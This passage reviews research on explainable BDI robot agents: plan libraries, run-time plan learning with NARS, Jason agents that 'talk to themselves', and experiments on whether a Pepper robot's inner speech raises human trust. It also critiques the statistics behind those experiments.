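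The "most useful plan" that Lanza, Seidita and Chella promise in their abstract is the first one in the Planner's library whose conditions hold, so the order of the plans can affect a patient's treatment. If Dr Haus adds a better treatment for fever but the old plan stays ahead of it, MyRob will choose the old one whenever both apply. To avoid this, he would have to revise the old therapy as well as add the new one.

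Lanza, Seidita and Chella validated the design with the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), in which analysts choose the qualities they want, devise tasks that would test them, and trace how well the architecture supports each task. The group chose robustness and concluded that the architecture was modular enough to react to changes at run time. They also identified a weakness in the design, since a plan may become invalid if a sudden event occurs while it is waiting for results from other processes.

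A review of this kind can reveal a bottleneck in a design, but it cannot show that a robot detects a fever or gives the right drug. The group tested the modules separately on a Pepper robot, using simulated input instead of readings from a real home. No patients took part, and the researchers left a trial in nursing homes for future work. The design also represents little of the doctor's point of view. MyRob learns whether Dr Haus consents but has no model of what he knows about Alice's condition or might have overlooked.

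### Plans that nobody wrote in advance

A doctor may not be available to supply a missing plan. For such cases, Lanza worked with Patrick Hammer and Pei Wang to connect Jason to the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program that draws tentative conclusions from incomplete evidence. When a Jason agent has no applicable plan for a goal, a recovery plan calls NARS with a translation of the agent's beliefs, goals and plan library. NARS tries to combine existing plans into a new one. It can also learn what its permitted operations do by trying them. If the evidence for a new plan is strong enough, the plan goes into Jason's library and the agent takes over again.

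In Lanza's test program, a robot in a bedroom had to serve someone in the kitchen, but its only plan for serving required it to be in the kitchen already. NARS generated a plan to get the robot there.

NARS also keeps track of whether plans work. It scores each one with an expectation value

e = c × (f − ½) + ½

where f is how often the plan has succeeded, as a proportion, and c is the confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. Suppose a plan works one time in four, so that f = 0.25. With little evidence (c = 0.2) its score is 0.45, but with much more (c = 0.8) the score falls to 0.30. If the threshold were 0.4, the agent would keep the plan at first and discard it once the failures had mounted up. In another small program, the system did drop a plan after several failures. Lanza contrasts this with a Jason program that removes a plan the first time it fails.

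Learning plans at run time means that a goal no longer has to fail because no prewritten plan applies, but it creates new problems for a team. A robot that learns by trying things out may be dangerous beside a patient, even if it would be acceptable in an empty room. Lanza suggests testing new plans in the simulator first, though the simulator shares the robot's mistaken beliefs. New plans are also harder to explain, because the robot's justifications depend on an assignment tree that designers draw beforehand, and a plan composed at run time is not in it. NARS may offer a solution, because it stores a plan as a condition, an operation and an expected result. This links an action to the beliefs it needs, and a robot could use the link to explain itself. In 2020, Lanza, Seidita and Chella still listed plan learning as a future addition to the medical system.

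*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2025) takes a different approach to the same limit. Its tool generates BDI plans automatically, using a logic for reasoning about what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do. The programmer no longer has to write each plan but does have to supply a model of the agents and their possible actions. The method therefore suits a game with known rules better than a meal, where unexpected spills can happen. It is useful for teamwork because it treats the other agents as having choices of their own. In such a model, the carer could clean the patient or pick up the glass, and the robot could have a plan for either. However, the logic covers what she is able to do, and the robot would still need a way to tell which she is about to do.

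## Does a robot that explains itself earn more trust?

The Palermo group expects people to trust a robot more readily if it can explain itself. Castelfranchi and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis. They argue that people delegate well when they know what a partner can and cannot do, and that a self-model gives a robot this information about itself. If the robot shares the information and justifies the results of its actions, its partner can judge how far to rely on the robot. They call this "some kind of reverse logic" because the trustee, not the trustor, provides the means of judging trust.

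The first step is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the group sometimes draws. Knowing a partner's limits makes trust better placed, which sometimes means less trust. Suppose the NAO tells its partner that it cannot grip wide boxes. She rightly trusts it less with those boxes than she did before and stops giving them to it, so the team drops fewer of them.

The third step assumes that the person believes the robot. If she doubts its grip, she may also doubt what it says about its grip, and go back to watching what it does. Castelfranchi and colleagues concede that in their present model the trustor still sets her level of trust by observing the robot. The robot's explanations add to what she sees.

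### An agent that sends messages to itself

In the 2019 design, the robot justified the result of an action. In 2022, Seidita and colleagues extended this to the whole action, from selection to execution, using the idea of inner speech. Psychologists have long observed that people talk to themselves to plan and to control what they do, and that children often do it aloud. The group wanted an agent that comments on its work in the same way. For each action α<sub>i</sub>, the agent runs four steps:

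```
evaluate(αi)
R ← rehearsal(αi, Bαi, D)
update(B, D)
J ← justify(αi, Bαi)
```

B stands for the agent's beliefs, D for its desires and B<sub>αi</sub> for the beliefs linked to the action. The agent first checks the conditions that should hold before and after the action. It then "rehearses" the action by reasoning about it together with its beliefs and goals. It uses the result, R, to update those beliefs and goals before producing the justification. For example, an agent that knows about an apple, the action of eating, and a norm that rules out combining the two can infer that it cannot eat the apple. If it also knows that it is not human, it can give that as the reason. The group gives no general rule for computing R.

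In Jason, the agent rehearses by sending itself a message with `.send`, the command agents normally use to inform or ask one another. The console displays the message so that people can read it.

Seidita and colleagues tried this in a program adapted from a Jason tutorial, with four software agents and no human. A Builder needs three types of resource, up to five of each, and three Collectors search a grid for them. In the original program the Builder made all the decisions. The group moved some of them to the Collectors, which gave the Collectors something to rehearse. With shortened names, their main plans are:

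```
+!check : not found(_)             <- move_to(next_cell).
+!check : found(R) & enough(R)     <- move_to(next_cell).
+!check : found(R) & not needed(R) <- .my_name(Me);
                                      .send(Me, tell, needed(R));
                                      !check.
+!check : found(R) & needed(R)     <- !stop_checking;
                                      !take(R, builder);
                                      !continue_mine.
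```

Suppose a Collector finds stone when the Builder has only two pieces. The first plan does not apply because the Collector has found something, and neither does the second, because it has no belief that there is enough stone. It does not yet believe that stone is needed, so it uses the third plan, sends itself the message `needed(stone)` and checks again. This time the fourth plan applies, so the Collector takes the stone to the Builder. Once the Builder has five pieces, it announces that this is enough. Each Collector that believed stone was needed then sends itself an `untell` message, which deletes the belief.

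The displayed message gives the Collector's conclusion but not its reason, which is that nobody has yet announced there is enough stone. The conclusion may also be wrong, because the plans as printed never check which resource the Builder has asked for. A Collector that found wood when the Builder had asked for stone would tell itself that wood was needed.

A programmer could get nearly the same behaviour from an ordinary belief update and a print command:

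```
+needed(R); .print("I need ", R)
```

The self-addressed message does add a label, because a Jason agent that receives a `tell` message stores the new belief with the sender's name, as Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando explain in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025). A Collector could therefore distinguish what it has told itself from what it has seen or heard from others, although the published plans make no use of this. *Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (2024), which describes another system that puts questions to itself, concedes that the technique is not fundamentally different from calling an internal function. Its advantages are that anyone can read the log and that the system handles its own questions in the same way as a user's. Both are good reasons for a programmer to use inner speech, but neither gives the agent any knowledge that an ordinary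 update would not.

### Self-disclosure and two proposals

In their 2023 design paper, Seidita and colleagues distinguish self-disclosure, in which a robot volunteers relevant information about itself, from explainability, the ability to make its actions and reasoning clear. A robot that stops and says its battery is low is explaining itself. Warning its partner before starting that the battery would last for only two trips would be self-disclosure, and would be more useful because the partner could still change the plan. The mechanism has no rule for deciding which information to volunteer.

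The paper proposes a design method with five phases: system requirements, team design, team implementation, system implementation and testing. It describes only the first two in detail. Designers start from a single goal shared by the whole team, break it into tasks, define roles for those tasks and only then choose an agent for each role. Seidita and colleagues, who call the method preliminary, derived it from one scenario in which a robot and a person set a table according to rules of etiquette.

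Seidita and Chella (2023), in *Explainability and self-disclosure for robot ethical introspection*, propose a similar extension for ethical decisions, such as how far a robot that assists a patient may intrude on the patient's privacy. They build on John Sullins's idea of "artificial phronesis", or practical wisdom in machines. One agent classifies the problem, another looks for similar cases and may consult people, and a third selects a plan. Rehearsal would then refine the agents' beliefs about ethical norms. The paper models how the agents could work together but reports no experiment. In a related project, Pipitone, Irene Seidita (not Valeria) and colleagues (2025) studied whether a robot's inner speech can improve a person's own ethical decisions. They describe their preliminary results as promising in *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*.

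### The experiment with people

Arianna Pipitone led the group's main test of inner speech and trust, and her co-authors included Valeria Seidita and Chella. Participants set a virtual table with a Pepper robot, either by dragging plates and cutlery across a tablet or by choosing requests for the robot from a list. Pepper always answered them in short, formal sentences. In the experimental condition it also thought aloud, with a different voice and rainbow-coloured lights. If a participant asked it to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, it wondered aloud whether he didn't know the rule or was testing it. It then asked whether he really wanted to break the rule, and if he did, it said it didn't want to disappoint him.

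The pandemic delayed the control group, so Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues first reported on 27 people who had all heard the robot's inner speech (*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, 2021). Their average trust rose from 65.70 to 68.91 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether the inner speech caused the rise or any session with the robot would have done the same.

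The full experiment, reported in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned people either to hear the robot's inner speech or to a control group that did not. After dropouts, 51 people remained, 33 who had heard the inner speech and 18 in the control group. Most were students, and none had interacted with a robot in person before. They filled in the second set of questionnaires 15 days after the first.

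| Measure | Inner speech, before → after | Control, before → after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.58 → 74.48 | 67.78 → 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 2.67 → 3.28 | 2.78 → 2.98 | 0.11 |

Trust rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 8.9 points with inner speech and 8.6 without. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting a robot may have hidden a smaller effect, and that the task involved no risk. Misplacing a virtual knife has no consequences, and trust matters most when people have something to lose.

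The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for the extra trust due to inner speech, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about −6 to +7 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that inner speech raises trust, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The results for animacy and intelligence are weak too. The researchers tested six outcomes, so a standard Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and neither result meets that threshold.

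The trust scores in the two papers are hard to reconcile. On the other questionnaires, the 33 people scored almost exactly as the first 27 had, which suggests that the larger group included the smaller one. If so, the six additional people would need to have averaged 99.5 on trust after the session, which is incompatible with the published spread of scores. Perhaps the researchers rescored the trust questionnaire, or one of the tables has an error.

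The 2023 design paper nevertheless claims that the group's studies demonstrated a significant increase in trust. It cites the preliminary report and *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021), which discusses how inner speech might influence trust. Neither supports the claim. The controlled experiment, which a journal had accepted that April, found no such effect.

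The design paper also acknowledges that these studies did not use agent technology and that the robot's speech was rather static. Pepper matched each event on the tablet to a number and looked up the sentence for that number. It had no self-model, and its inner speech was largely personal remarks and jokes. The control robot also gave objective feedback, so the experiment mostly compared a chatty robot with a formal one. It didn't directly test the BDI system, whose explanations would come from the agent's own beliefs.

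### Trust and trustworthiness

Even a clear rise in trust would not have shown that the robot deserved it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) defines trustworthiness as a property of the robot, based on factors such as capacities, reliability and safety. Trust is the person's attitude, and it can be too high or too low. In the Pepper experiment, both robots used the same lookup method, yet intelligence ratings moved in favour of the one that talked to itself.

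Medical staff can be influenced in similar ways. Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, found only three studies of how much staff trusted robots they had worked with. In one of these, 30 healthcare workers trusted a robot more when the researchers introduced it as a character instead of a machine, and more still when it had an expressive face, though neither change made it better at its job.

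*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the AI too much. In a neuroradiology study, GPT-4's detailed, fluent rationales led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

The Palermo group's best reply is that its robots should mainly explain failures and disclose limits. A robot that says it cannot lift a box does not make itself look more capable. The 2023 design paper argues that such disclosures let people make an informed choice about whether to rely on the robot, and research on other AI systems supports this. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people make better decisions about when to rely on an AI if its explanations show where and why it might fail than if they give a generic account of its reasoning.

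This reply works when the robot's beliefs are correct. Seidita and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their approach needs complete and accurate knowledge, and robots often lack it. The NAO that registered one obstacle twice would have explained that something was blocking its path, accurately reporting a false belief. A person in the room could see that the path was clear and conclude that the robot had misread its sensors, so even a false explanation can help someone who can check it. Dr Haus, supervising from his office, could not check it, and a plausible but false explanation might make him more confident than silence would.

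Recent experiments do not agree on whether a robot's explanations raise trust:

- Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it later recovered better if the robot had explained.
- Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot*, interaction, found that a robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust during conflicts over how to do a task. Giving people more control did increase it.
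- *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between trust in a robot and satisfaction with its explanations. This may mean that good explanations build trust, or that people who already trust a robot are easier to satisfy.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence because its explanations came from the structure of a BDI agent. In Winikoff's coffee example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you do that?" contains six facts about the agent's goal, available options and preferences. A contrastive answer explains why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, and needs only two facts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. The Palermo `justify` function cannot give this kind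 of answer because it links an action to the beliefs the action requires, but not to the alternatives the robot rejected.

Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. People trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with median scores of about 3.5 and 3.1 out of 5. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. The Palermo design could have the same problem, because its agent produces a justification for every action.

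### Answering in ordinary language

The group has since used large language models to make a robot's speech less static. In *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025), Belcamino, Carfì, Seidita, Chella and a colleague describe a Pepper robot that gives dietary advice. A language model generates its inner speech, checks whether a request contains enough information and asks the user for anything missing. A database stores allergies and nutritional needs, and a separate logic program chooses the meals. The inner speech takes about a second to generate. The researchers ran a small user study of how well the inner speech conveyed the user's request and the robot's intended action. They accurately describe the earlier trust experiment as a finding about animacy and intelligence. This robot is not a BDI agent, so it doesn't test the group's self-model either.

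*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) keeps the BDI agent and uses a language model only to translate. It is designed to let people question existing Jason agents without changing the agents' source code. An interpreter agent first sends the other agents plans for sharing what they know. When a person types a question, the system finds the agent's term closest in meaning, and the language model builds a Jason message around it. The model then turns the agent's reply into ordinary sentences. In one demonstration, a user asks how a household robot makes sure its owner has beer, and the system describes the robot's plans and the conditions for using them.

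These answers explain how an agent deals with a type of event, not why a particular action failed. If the NAO dropped its box, a user could ask about its plans and beliefs but would have to work out the cause from the replies. The Palermo self-model links the failed action to the relevant belief, but the user cannot ask follow-up questions. Since both systems use Jason, a programmer could combine them by calling the `justify` function when a user asks a question such as "why did you stop?"

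Translation would then be another source of error. In tests across ten subject areas, Gatti and colleagues found that the system picked the right term 83% of the time. It correctly recognised whether the person was telling or asking something 64% of the time, and got the exact content of the message right only 25% of the time. The best models scored over 90% and 45% on the last two tasks, and some mistakes were as minor as a wrong capital letter. These figures are for translating people's sentences into messages. Gatti and colleagues did not measure how accurately the system translates the agent's replies. An error there could give a person a false reason even if the agent had supplied the right one.
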